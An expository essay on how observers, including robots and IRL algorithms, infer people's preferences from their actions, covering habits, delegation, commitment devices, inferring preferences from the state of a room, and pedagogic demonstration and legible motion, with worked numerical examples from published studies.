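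People may also want control for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports experiments in which people valued the right to make a decision beyond what it earned them. Suppose that V is 120 and that the woman's dislike of letting a stranger decide how to clean her house lowers the value of hiring by 10, to 58. Cleaning it herself is worth 60, so she cleans. A model with no term for control can fit this choice perfectly and still lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. An observer who knows that p is 0.9 will conclude that V is above 200, and one who knows that V is 120 will conclude that she gives the cleaner less than an 83% chance of success.

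The observer could learn more by offering her a cleaner who is certain to succeed, still for 40. This woman would accept, because she would save 20 and give up only 10 worth of control. If someone refuses such an offer and does the work herself, distrust can't be the reason. She must value control, or something else about doing the job herself, such as the exercise, at 20 or more.

### Sharing the work

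People also divide up work without paying each other. If two friends make a salad and one of them never touches the tomatoes, she has probably seen that her friend is already chopping them. An observer who looked only at her actions might conclude that she doesn't like tomatoes.

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for working out who is doing what. They tested it in small simulated kitchens based on the video game Overcooked, where the agents could not communicate. With two cooks and two jobs, there are four possible allocations, since the cooks can split the jobs in two ways or both work on either one. Each agent starts with a prior that rules out jobs nobody can begin yet and favours those that need less time. It then updates this prior by Bayes' rule, using a Boltzmann formula in which Q is the value of a movement for finishing a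 particular job.

Suppose all four allocations start equally likely, β is 1, and a step towards the right ingredient is worth 1 unit more than a step towards the wrong one. If Ann steps towards the tomato and Ben towards the lettuce, the probability that Ann is on tomatoes and Ben on lettuce rises from 25% to 53%. If they each take another such step, it rises to 78%.

Pairs of agents using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 time steps on average and completed 98% of the jobs. Pairs in which each agent ignored its partner and took whatever job it could finish fastest needed 71.1 steps and completed only 57%. Most of this advantage seems to come from the prior, because agents that had the same prior but never updated it needed only 37.6 steps. That is not very surprising for identical agents, since they begin with similar ideas about how to share the work. But agents using Bayesian Delegation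 also did better than the alternatives when paired with a different kind of agent. Wang and colleagues then asked people to watch the cooks and judge who was working on what, and Bayesian Delegation predicted their judgements better than the other methods tested.

The agents all know the recipe and want the same salad, so they only have to infer who is doing which part, not what anyone wants. An observer who did not know what Ann wanted would have to infer both the recipe and who is doing which part. Her chopping would then be evidence that she wants the whole salad, including the tomatoes.

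### The usual café

A man has lunch at the same café every working day. On one day in five, another café nearby would be better for him by 3 units, but he can't tell which day without checking both menus and thinking about it every morning. That effort would take away 1 unit a day. Over a five-day week, he would gain 3 units by deciding afresh and lose 5 to the effort, so he is better off going to his usual café without thinking about it.

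Suppose an observer watches him on soup day. The observer knows both menus, assumes β = 1, and initially thinks he is equally likely to prefer either café by 3 units that day. When he walks to the usual one, the observer's odds that he prefers it rise to e^3, or about 20 to 1, even though he prefers the other café that day.

An observer who treats the routine itself as the choice will draw a much weaker conclusion. The routine is worth keeping as long as the weekly gain from checking is less than 5, so the observer can conclude only that the other café is better by less than 5 on its good day, if it is better at all. If soup day were always Friday, he could go there on Fridays without any daily thinking, and his failure to do so would be fairly good evidence that he doesn't much want the soup.

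The observer could also wait for a day when thinking about the choice takes little effort. If a colleague mentions the soup on the way out and he changes direction, he had a preference that didn't show in his routine.

A lot of everyday behaviour seems to start out of habit. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, sent 105 people in Britain and Australia six prompts a day for a week, asking what they were doing and how far it was habitual or intended. Habit had triggered 65% of the behaviours, and people carried out 88% of them habitually. The two figures can differ because someone may deliberately decide to drive to a funeral and still change gear without thinking.

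People's behaviour matched their intentions 76% of the time. A University of Surrey press release, *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), adds that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and intended. Together, these figures imply that people intended about 71% of the behaviours that habit triggered and about 86% of the rest. So a habit usually gets the person what they want, but it is a somewhat less reliable sign of what they want than a fresh decision. The study's main weakness is that people rated their own behaviour, and they may not always know whether they acted out of habit.

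Another way to save effort is to plan with a simplified picture of the world. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a woman who would much rather have coffee at a family bakery than at a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she plans as if every building were an obstacle, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the way through will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

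Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes in which some blocks had gaps a person could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker who ignored the gaps preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one maze out of three. An observer that inferred only rewards was confident that the walker preferred the yellow goal. An observer that also inferred whether the walker understood the gaps correctly identified the preference for pink, although the walker had gone to yellow twice as often. The researchers showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the second observer's.

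They also give a worst-case limit on how much an observer can lose by misjudging the person's picture of the world. The limit is proportional to the size of the mistake and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The loss may be far smaller in practice, but the limit suggests that the danger is greatest with people who look far ahead.

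People also differ in how much thinking they are willing or able to do. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats this amount as another thing to infer. In its example, an agent goes to an orange star when the route is simple, but settles for a blue star when reaching the orange one requires a harder search. An observer who sees both cases can infer that the agent prefers orange and roughly how much planning it can manage. The observer could then help with a small early hint, such as "move right". An observer who saw only the harder case might instead lead the agent to more blue stars.

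### Paying to have fewer options

Sometimes a person pays to make an option unavailable. In the standard model this never makes sense, because someone who chooses well can ignore an option she doesn't want. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the example of paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed at 6 a.m. An observer using the standard model would have to conclude that the person made a mistake or values having a trainer for its own sake.

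Hyperbolic discounting can explain such behaviour, but Peysakhovich uses a model in which two systems shape each decision. System 1 is fast and automatic, system 2 is slow and deliberate, and each has its own reward function. The person maximises the system 2 reward minus the effort of self-control, which is the system 1 reward she gives up multiplied by ψ, a number for how hard self-control is.

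A woman on a diet is choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while the smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. If she chooses the doughnut now, she gets −1. If she chooses the smoothie, she gets 1 − ψ, where ψ is what she loses by resisting the doughnut. She drinks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

Suppose ψ is 3, so she eats the doughnut. Now suppose she chooses today what she will eat tomorrow. A day's delay multiplies system 1 rewards by 0.6 and system 2 rewards by 0.99, so the temptation shrinks much more than the benefit. The doughnut is now worth −0.99 and the smoothie is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81. She prefers the smoothie, but she knows that tomorrow she will want the doughnut, so making sure today that there will be no doughnut tomorrow is worth up to 0.18 to her. Her preference reverses in this way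 for any ψ between 2 and 3.3.

Peysakhovich also placed the doughnut and the smoothie on a grid and computed how such a person would walk. With ψ at 5, she takes a detour round the doughnut to reach the smoothie. The width of the detour depends on how the model calculates the effort of self-control. If system 1 correctly predicts that she will keep resisting, she passes one step away from the doughnut. If it always predicts that she will give in at the next step, she has something to resist at every step and stays much further away.

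He then gave an observer 50 simulated walks from every starting point, along with the true discount rates. Using standard IRL, the observer inferred that the person liked doughnuts. She ate the doughnut when she started right next to it, and a model with one reward function can explain this only by giving the doughnut a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this result would bring her doughnuts. With the correct two-system model, the observer found that only system 1 liked them. With the wrong version of the two-system model, the observer got the order of preferences right in one direction and wrong in the other, so including two systems doesn't guarantee a correct inference.

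These are simulations, but *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied real commitments. It followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Members could pay by the month, by the year or by the visit. Those who paid the full monthly fee, which averaged about $75 in the first six months, went 4.4 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Eighty percent of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit.

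One explanation is that the contract is a commitment device. A member who knows she will be lazy in February may sensibly pay more in January to make her later self more likely to go, since each visit costs her nothing extra once she has paid the monthly fee. On this view, the extra $7 a visit is the price of the commitment, and the contract is strong evidence that she values exercise.

The data fit this explanation only in part. Members predicted that they would go 9.5 times a month but went about 4.2 times. At $75 a month, 9.5 visits would have cost under $8 each, so many members probably thought they were getting a bargain. They also let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that people who had stopped going altogether, and who correctly foresaw their own procrastination, would cancel within about five days. People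 who were overconfident about their future self-control would take about as long as the real members did. Overconfidence about future efficiency, meaning how readily people will get round to such tasks, could also explain the whole pattern.

DellaVigna and Malmendier warn that an observer who saw only the contracts, and assumed that people predict their own behaviour correctly, would conclude that monthly members go to the gym at least twice a week. The contract is good evidence of what a member expected to do, but weaker evidence that she would pay for commitment if she knew how rarely she would go.

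Even an observer with both the contracts and the attendance records has to decide which to treat as evidence of what the member wants, because the member paid to exercise and then stayed at home. Peysakhovich assumes that the system 2 reward is what the person really wants, and does not infer this from her walks. A post called *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests treating an influence on a person's choices as a bias only if she herself regards it as one. If so, paying to remove an option is unusually useful evidence. The dieter who pays to have no doughnut in the house shows that she rejects her own later choice, but merely eating kale on Monday and a doughnut on Tuesday would not show which choice she endorses.

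### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task, such as studying for a law exam, for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she simply enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands her goal could predict all 100 correctly, but only with an accurate idea of how each day's work contributes to it. If this second observer gets even two days wrong, for example by misjudging which days she takes off, the first will have made more correct predictions despite having the wrong explanation.

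A fairer test than counting correct predictions would also consider how confident each prediction was. Suppose the first observer gives a 99% probability to boring work on every day, and so only 1% to what she does on day 100. The probability of the whole record is then 0.99^99 × 0.01, or about 0.4%. If the second observer, who has the right explanation, gives each day's action a probability of 98%, the probability of the record is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The record now favours the right explanation by 36 to 1, even though that explanation predicted slightly worse on each of the first 99 days. But if the second observer gives 94% a day instead of 98%, the record favours the wrong explanation by nearly 2 to 1. The right explanation predicts better only on day 100, so an observer who stops watching on day 99 will favour the wrong one in both cases.

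Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues than this. For example, someone studying for an exam chooses which chapters to read differently from someone who merely likes reading. They find the objection reasonable but are not fully reassured, because a model that captures the real mechanism can still predict worse than a simpler one. In language modelling, programs with no built-in grammar had predicted the next word better than programs designed around sentence structure.

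The mistake becomes obvious if a shortcut appears, such as permission to take the exam next week. The observer who thinks she enjoys boring work will predict that she turns it down. Economists face the same problem when they forecast the effects of a reform. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Economists there used drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what drivers want, and then predicted what would happen under a lower tax. If such a model treated people who were putting off a purchase because of the tax as attached to their old cars, it would fit past behaviour well but mispredict the effects of the reform.

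How much an observer learns also depends on when they watch. Suppose each boring day gives the student a reward of −1 and she doesn't discount future rewards. Starting on day 1, with 99 such days ahead, shows that she values the goal at more than 99 units. Continuing on day 90, with ten left, shows only that she values it at more than 10. An observer who knows her plan therefore learns most at the beginning, when an observer who doesn't know it has the least reason to suspect that she has one.

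Long plans are hard to detect in most of the available data, which consist of short glimpses of many people. Economists call such data repeated cross-sections, as opposed to panel data, which follow the same people over time. Suppose that 100 people are following the same plan, which takes 99 days of boring work and succeeds on the 100th, and that each person started on a different day. If a website records what they all do on one day, it will show 99 people doing something boring and one enjoying a success. A population with no plans, in which 99 people like boring tasks and one does not, would produce the same records. Recording more people this way would not help an observer distinguish the two populations, but following a single person for 100 days would.

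Some companies do follow individuals for years, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that these records cover only what people do online. A company may see a student doing the boring part of her plan, reading course notes most evenings, but never see her sit the exam or start the internship she got because of it, which was the reward.

### Looking at what people leave behind

An observer who can't watch people for 100 days can instead infer their preferences from the results of their actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that when a robot enters a place where people live, those people have already arranged it to suit their preferences. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, somebody has presumably been taking care not to knock it over.

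Suppose Alice has crossed the room 100 times. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a 5% chance of breaking it on each crossing, and the chance that it survives all 100 is about 0.6%. If she does care, she has a 0.1% chance of breaking it on each crossing, and the chance that it survives is about 90%. A robot that sees the vase intact can therefore multiply the odds that she cares by about 150, even if it has never seen her move.

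The method that Shah and colleagues developed does this for whole histories. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted that would end in the state the robot sees:

P(state | R) = Σ P(history | R)

The sum covers every history that ends in that state, with Alice modelled as Boltzmann-rational. The method then chooses the reward function that makes the observed state most likely, after allowing for a prior. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, an article for general readers, that this works because some states take effort to maintain. A vase gathers dust whatever Alice wants, so the dust reveals little, but the vase stays intact only if she is careful.

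They tested the method in five small grid worlds, giving the robot an incomplete reward function to see whether it could fill in the rest:

- In the first room, the robot had to reach a door and nobody had told it to avoid the vase. It went round the vase.
- In the second, there was also a toy train moving along a track. The robot left it alone. A robot with a simpler rule, which penalised any change to the room, immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place.
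- In the third, the robot had no instructions at all. It saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.
- In the fourth, one of two batteries was gone and the toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the other battery. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because using one up to run a train looks much the same as wanting to be rid of it.
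- In the fifth, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot broke it.

The last result follows from the same arithmetic as the first. If Alice never goes near the vase, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so its survival is no evidence about her preferences. The simpler rules that penalised change did better here because they protect everything, regardless of why it is there. Shah and colleagues note that the failure depends on the robot knowing where Alice started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would pass the vase, and its survival would again be evidence about whether she cares about it.

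Mess is harder to interpret than order. If Alice's room is untidy, the inferred reward function will not favour tidiness, even if she has just asked the robot to tidy up. Ideally, Shah and Krasheninnikov would have the robot ask her what to do when her request conflicts with the inferred reward, but in their experiments they added the inferred reward to the one specified by the request, with an adjustable weight. Asking seems much better, because an untidy room may show only that, as with the woman who doesn't clean, tidying is more trouble than it is worth to Alice, and a robot that does the work would spare her that trouble.

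These experiments assume that the robot knows exactly how the world works and which features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed both assumptions by training neural networks to identify useful features and to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single snapshot, but the snapshot came from a program performing the skill optimally, which provides much cleaner evidence than the state of a real living room.

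Looking at results can help with delegation, since the floor is clean whether its owner mopped it or paid someone else to. But Shah and colleagues' method explains the state through Alice's own past actions, so if she hires a cleaner, the model has to include the cleaner. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes a more direct reading, in which the observer treats the present state as something people have chosen from all the possible states, and so doesn't need to reconstruct who did what. For example, if a carpet lies beside a paved path and nobody has walked on it, the robot should keep off it too. The drawback is that the observer treats everything in a rented house as the tenant's choice, including wallpaper the landlord chose.

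## Acting to be understood: how showing differs from doing

A woman who hires a cleaner, or a man who eats at his usual café, would do the same if nobody were watching, but a father teaching his daughter to tie her shoes ties them differently for her. He slows down, exaggerates the movements, and pauses at the difficult parts or repeats them.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) explains such behaviour by distinguishing two kinds of planning. Instrumental planning aims at states of the world, such as a tied shoe. Belief-directed planning, which makes an action communicative, aims at what an observer believes, such as the daughter's idea of how the loops go. Both require the father to have a model of how his actions affect the laces, but belief-directed planning also requires a model of his daughter, so that he can predict what she will conclude from each movement.

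Most communicative actions are meant both to show something and to get it done. A father showing how to tie shoes, for example, also wants the shoes tied. These aims can conflict, since the clearest way to tie a shoe is rarely the fastest.

People also communicate through actions when they aren't teaching. Ho and colleagues mention giving roses on Valentine's Day to convey feelings and driving a Maserati to convey income. An observer who treated these as direct actions would infer that the giver likes roses and that the driver needs to get places quickly.

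### From doing to showing

In one example of how an action can carry a message, a woman crosses a board to reach a goal and can take either of two equally short routes. One goes over white tiles, which are always safe. The other goes over orange tiles, which are either safe or take 2 points from her. She knows which, but the man watching her doesn't, and he starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. Ho and colleagues build up communication in four steps, each relying on the one before.

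The literal demonstrator simply does the task. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If orange is safe, the two routes are worth the same to her, so she takes each half the time. If orange is dangerous, she crosses it by mistake 12% of the time.

The literal observer assumes he is watching a literal demonstrator and applies Bayes' rule. If she crosses the orange tiles, the probability that they are safe is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.12), or 81%. If she takes the white route, the probability that the orange tiles are dangerous is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. The white route is weak evidence because she would often take it even if the orange tiles were safe.

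The pedagogic demonstrator knows how a literal observer would react, and plans accordingly. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe her with a modified reward:

r′ = r + κ × (change in the observer's belief in the true reward)

Here r is the ordinary reward for a step. The change in belief is the probability the observer gives to the true reward function after the step, minus the probability he gave it before. The number κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets how much she cares about informing him. (Notation varies here too, and the appendix to *Communication in Action* uses β for this weight.)

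Suppose κ is 5. If orange is safe, crossing it raises the observer's belief in the truth from 50% to 81%, which is worth about 1.5 to her. Taking the white route would lower it to 36%, which is worth about −0.7. She therefore crosses orange 90% of the time instead of 50%. If orange is dangerous, both parts of her reward are higher on the white route, and she crosses orange only about 1% of the time.

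The pragmatic observer assumes that he is watching a pedagogic demonstrator, and he draws stronger conclusions from the same two routes.

| What she does | Literal observer | Pragmatic observer |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the orange tiles | 81% sure that orange is safe | 98% sure that orange is safe |
| Takes the white route | 64% sure that orange is dangerous | 91% sure that orange is dangerous |

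In principle, this hierarchy could continue indefinitely, with a demonstrator who plans for the pragmatic observer, an observer who expects that, and so on. Ho and colleagues mostly stop at these four roles because the predictive power of such hierarchies comes from the first few levels. They also add an observer who is unsure whether the demonstrator is teaching and infers this together with the reward. People seem able to make that kind of judgement. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that people expect communicative movements to reveal efficiently that they have no external goal, and use this expectation to recognise them.

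### How much a lesson is worth

When κ is 0, the pedagogic demonstrator is the same as a literal one. As κ rises, she gives up more reward to inform the observer. If she doesn't discount the future, the changes in belief over a whole demonstration add up to the observer's final belief minus his initial one, so the total value she can get from teaching is limited.

With three colours that can each be safe or dangerous, for example, there are eight possible reward functions. If they start out equally likely, the observer gives the true one a probability of 1/8, and removing all his doubt is worth κ × 7/8 to the demonstrator. Ho and colleagues used κ = 10 in their simulations of this case, so removing all doubt is worth 8.75 points. A demonstrator with that κ would step on up to four dangerous tiles, losing 2 points on each, if no smaller loss would convince the observer. Repeating the lesson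 is worth less each time, because the observer has less doubt left.

The formula also penalises misleading actions. If κ were negative, the formula would reward them and describe someone trying to hide what she wants.

Ho and colleagues' earlier model, in *Showing versus Doing*, had no such trade-off. In it, a teacher picks whole routes according to how strongly each would convince a literal observer of the truth, with no separate term for what she spends on the route. The newer model adds belief to the ordinary reward, so it can describe a teacher who wants to be clear but has limited time or money.

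### "I ate some of the pizza"

If a friend says she ate some of the pizza in the fridge, you expect to find some left. The sentence would be literally true even if she had eaten all of it. But you both know she means to inform you and would have said "all" if nothing were left. Linguists call this inference an implicature. It goes beyond the literal meaning of the words and depends on what else the speaker could have said.

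The white route in the example works the same way. It is compatible with safe orange tiles, just as "some" is compatible with "all", but the pragmatic observer concludes that orange is dangerous because a teacher who wanted to tell him it was safe would have used a better available signal. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, note that this kind of analysis should in principle also cover communication without words.

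However, a listener can start from the conventional meanings of words, and most actions have none. Ho and colleagues propose that an observer starts from what the action would reveal if the person were merely pursuing a goal. Their example is a cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars while riding beside a friend. This has no conventional meaning, but the friend sees that she stays upright and that she did it while he was looking, so he understands that she doesn't need her hands to balance.

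### Showing which tiles are safe

Ho and colleagues tested these ideas on people in a larger version of the tile task. Their first experiment, which reanalyses data from *Showing versus Doing*, had 58 participants, who moved a circle across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles carried no penalty. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe or lost the participant 2 points, and every point was worth 2 cents. Participants practised with all eight possible reward functions, and the researchers then told them on each round which colours were safe.

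The 29 people in the Do condition only played. The 29 in the Show condition also knew that a partner would watch them without seeing their points, and would then use what the partner had learned on a different grid. The partner's winnings would be added to their own.

People in the Do condition took efficient routes. Those in the Show condition took detours to cross several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the colours visited, which is 0 if someone steps on only one colour and highest if they step equally on all three. Entropy averaged 0.50 in the Show condition and 0.39 in the Do condition.

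To check whether people in the Show condition were just wandering about, the researchers fitted two models to each person. One was purely instrumental and could be as random as the data required. The other added belief-directed planning. The larger model includes the smaller one as a special case, so it can never fit worse, and the researchers had to test whether it fit better by more than chance would allow.

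In the Do condition, adding three parameters to the purely instrumental model did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.15), so the researchers could not reject the simpler model. In the Show condition they rejected it decisively (p < 10⁻³⁹). The statistic for the improvement in fit averaged 3.5 per person in the Do condition, close to the 3 expected by chance from three extra parameters, and 13.5 in the Show condition. The estimates of κ averaged about 2.6 in the Do condition and 5.3 in the Show condition. At 5.3, removing all of an observer's doubt would be worth about 4.6 points, slightly more than the penalty for two dangerous tiles.

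People change their behaviour when they want to be understood, seemingly in a targeted way. The next experiment tested whether this helps observers. Ho and colleagues recruited two new observers for every combination of the 464 demonstrations and two instructions. Some observers learned only that they would be watching a partner. The others also read that the partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe and dangerous. Each observer watched one demonstration, judged whether each colour was safe, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

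Ho and colleagues report that demonstrations from the Show condition increased accuracy "by 1.5 times", and that telling observers about the partner's intention increased it by 1.14 times. These figures are odds ratios, not ratios of percentages, and come from a logistic regression with coefficients of 0.40 and 0.13 (e^0.40 is 1.49 and e^0.13 is 1.14). For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 77%.

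The demonstrator's effort therefore helped observers a fair amount, but knowing about that effort helped them only slightly more. Knowing about it raised their confidence by 3.6 points, about as much as the better demonstrations did (3.3 points). Switching from literal to pragmatic interpretation made a much bigger difference in the two-route example. Real observers may have gained less because some of those who weren't given the extra instruction guessed that the demonstration was for their benefit.

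Colours in this task could only be neutral or harmful. An observer who saw someone loop over the orange tiles could not conclude that she enjoyed orange, because the instructions ruled that out. Nobody rules it out outside the laboratory, where a slow cleaning lesson can pass for a love of scrubbing. (In *Showing versus Doing*, even a standard IRL algorithm learned more from showing than from doing.)

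### Taking risks to make a point

A demonstration can produce evidence that anyone could use, as when a teacher operates a can opener and the lid comes off. It can also reveal what the teacher expects to happen, even if the can opener breaks. Ho and colleagues designed another task to separate these two sources of information.

Eighty people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. A player on a green "jumper" tile might leap over the next tile and so avoid a red one. On some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times in four, and on others they were weak and worked one time in four. All the participants knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the Show condition also knew that a partner would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and that they themselves would win or lose 50 points depending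 on the partner's answer.

People in the Show condition made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people in the Do condition. That alone doesn't show that they were thinking about an observer who reads intentions, because extra jumps would also help someone who only counts how often jumping works. But the odds that a given jump was risky, meaning that it could end on a red tile, were also about 2.7 times higher in the Show condition.

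A risky jump can be informative even when it fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a player can jump over a red tile or take a detour that loses 4 points. Jumping loses an average of 2.5 points with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones, so it is worth trying only with strong jumpers. The player jumps and lands on the red tile. An observer who considers only this outcome will favour weak jumpers by 3 to 1, since they fail three times as often. An observer who also considers her choice, and assumes β = 1, will calculate that she was about 28 times as likely to try the jump if the jumpers were strong. Together, the choice and the failed jump favour strong jumpers by about 9 to 1.

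Ho and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who planned for an observer that could only count outcomes. She jumped more often but did not take more risks. Only a demonstrator who expected the observer to reason about her intentions did both, as the human participants did. This seems to be the study's best evidence that people think about how others will interpret them when they are showing something.

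The model comparison was less clear-cut than in the tile task because the belief-directed model fitted significantly better in both conditions. Even people in the Do condition therefore departed somewhat from the purely instrumental model. The improvement in fit was still far larger in the Show condition, at about 32 per person compared with 4.5 in the Do condition.

The researchers then showed these demonstrations to 320 observers. They report that showing raised the odds of a correct answer 2.31 times, although their coefficient of 0.90 implies nearly 2.5. Telling observers that the partner was trying to teach them had no effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that because observers had only two possibilities to tell apart, instead of eight, the demonstrations were already clear enough that interpreting them as teaching could add little. That is plausible, but while these experiments strongly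 support the claim that demonstrators act pedagogically, the evidence that adult observers interpret pragmatically is limited to one small effect, alongside one null result.

### What children make of a demonstration

Interpretation seems to matter more in some studies of children, which Ho and colleagues reanalysed with the same model. Butler and Markman had an experimenter tidy away a wooden block, which ended up on some paperclips and picked them up magnetically. For some children she made this look like an accident and said "Oops!" For others she put the block there deliberately without engaging the child. For the rest she did so after saying "Look, watch this". Afterwards the children played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds she had told to watch explored these blocks more and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them. The accidental version and the deliberate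 version without engagement had similar effects, and three-year-olds did not show the same pattern.

The model can explain this. To a literal observer, putting a block on paperclips is an odd thing to do while tidying up, whether by accident or on purpose, so the observer treats it as noise. The clips sticking to the block are still some evidence that it is magnetic. A pragmatic observer can infer that she put the block there so the child would see what happens, which makes the evidence stronger.

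Infants can also take a demonstrator's circumstances into account. In a study by Király, Csibra and Gergely, an adult switched on a light by touching it with her head. When she first got the infants' attention, they were more likely to copy the head movement if her hands had been free than if they had been holding a blanket. With her hands free, she could have used them to touch the light, so using her head suggested that the head mattered. The researchers detected no difference when she had not first got the infants' attention.

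In a third study, by Hernik and Csibra, infants saw an upturned flower pot apparently peel a banana. They remained surprised at a later unpeeled banana across repeated tests only if the demonstrator had addressed them. When the pot had no effect on the banana, addressing them made no detectable difference, presumably because they had seen nothing worth learning.

All this fits the idea that people interpret demonstrations differently when they think someone is teaching them. But Ho and colleagues built these models after the results were known, so their fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

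### When the lesson has to carry over

In the tile experiment, the partner was going to play on a different grid, which Ho and colleagues regard as essential. If the grid had been the same, the demonstrator could have taken the quickest route, and the partner could have copied it without learning which colours were safe. Showing is worth extra effort when the observer needs to learn something that applies to new situations, such as which features of the world are good or bad.

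Ho and colleagues illustrate this in *Showing versus Doing* with a teacher who wants to convey the idea of even numbers. The examples {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely if someone draws even numbers at random, with replacement, but they teach very different things. If the even numbers run from 2 to 202, there are 101 of them, and the chance of drawing three 2s is about one in a million. A learner who thinks the teacher might just mean "the number 2" will therefore favour that idea by about a million to one after seeing {2, 2, 2}, whereas {2, 18, 202} rules it out.

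However, people show even when they don't strictly need to. In another experiment from the same paper, 59 people walked to one of three possible goals on a grid. Reaching a goal was enough to show where it was. Yet on trials with two of the goals, people who were showing took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.8 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Some also swerved on their way to the remaining goal, which the model had not predicted.

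### Legible and predictable motion

The less ambiguous routes in that experiment helped an observer tell early where a person was heading. In robotics, Anca Dragan and colleagues draw a related distinction between predictable and legible motion. Motion is predictable if it is what someone who already knew the goal would expect, so P(motion | goal) is high. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, so P(goal | motion) is high.

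On the grid, two equally predictable first steps can reveal different amounts about the walker's goal. Suppose one goal is above and to the right of her, the other is directly to her right, and they are equally likely. She always takes a shortest route, and if she wants the upper goal, she is equally likely to start by going up or right. A first step up raises the probability that she wants the upper goal from 50% to 100%. A first step to the right lowers it to 33%, because she would always start that way if she wanted the other goal.

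In this case she gives up nothing by being legible, but legible movement is usually less efficient. When two cups stand side by side, the most efficient reach for the right-hand one is a straight line, which for the first few centimetres could be a reach for either. A reach that curves out to the right makes the goal clearer sooner, but it is longer and would puzzle someone who already knew which cup the person wanted. A literal demonstrator tends to move predictably and a pedagogic one legibly, so an observer who expects only efficient movement may mistake the curve for clumsiness or for an attempt to avoid something on the table.

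### Do teachers really think about what learners believe?

It is hard to work out what somebody else knows and how they will interpret each action, so a teacher might instead follow a simple rule, such as going slowly or touching every safe colour. A pragmatic observer might infer that orange is unsafe because the teacher would otherwise have shown him that it was safe. That inference is good only if she has considered what he doesn't know, and a teacher who follows a rule may leave things out for other reasons.

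Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026) defend the simpler account in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*. They argue that those who explain teaching by theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's thoughts, confuse the function of teaching with how people achieve it, and overlook simple mechanisms such as heuristics.

Some evidence suggests that teachers represent learners' beliefs. Vélez, Chen and colleagues, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach someone the answers to multiple-choice questions. They found representations of the learner's beliefs in regions associated with thinking about other minds. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach patterns by making necklaces. The necklaces were simpler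 than chance would produce. A model of a teacher who tries to maximise the learner's belief in the right patterns captured this preference, since simple examples have fewer alternative interpretations. But a teacher whose only rule was to keep things simple might make much the same necklaces, so they don't settle whether teachers represent learners' beliefs.

Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts against each other in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. In their task, a learner moves down through a network of circles, each worth points, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees all the links and one path the learner took, and can reveal a single link.

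In an example from the instructions, the learner goes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4 points. Taking a link from the middle circle to a circle worth 3 would have brought the total to 6. A learner who knew about that link would have used it, so the teacher can tell that this learner doesn't know about it. The teacher should therefore reveal it.

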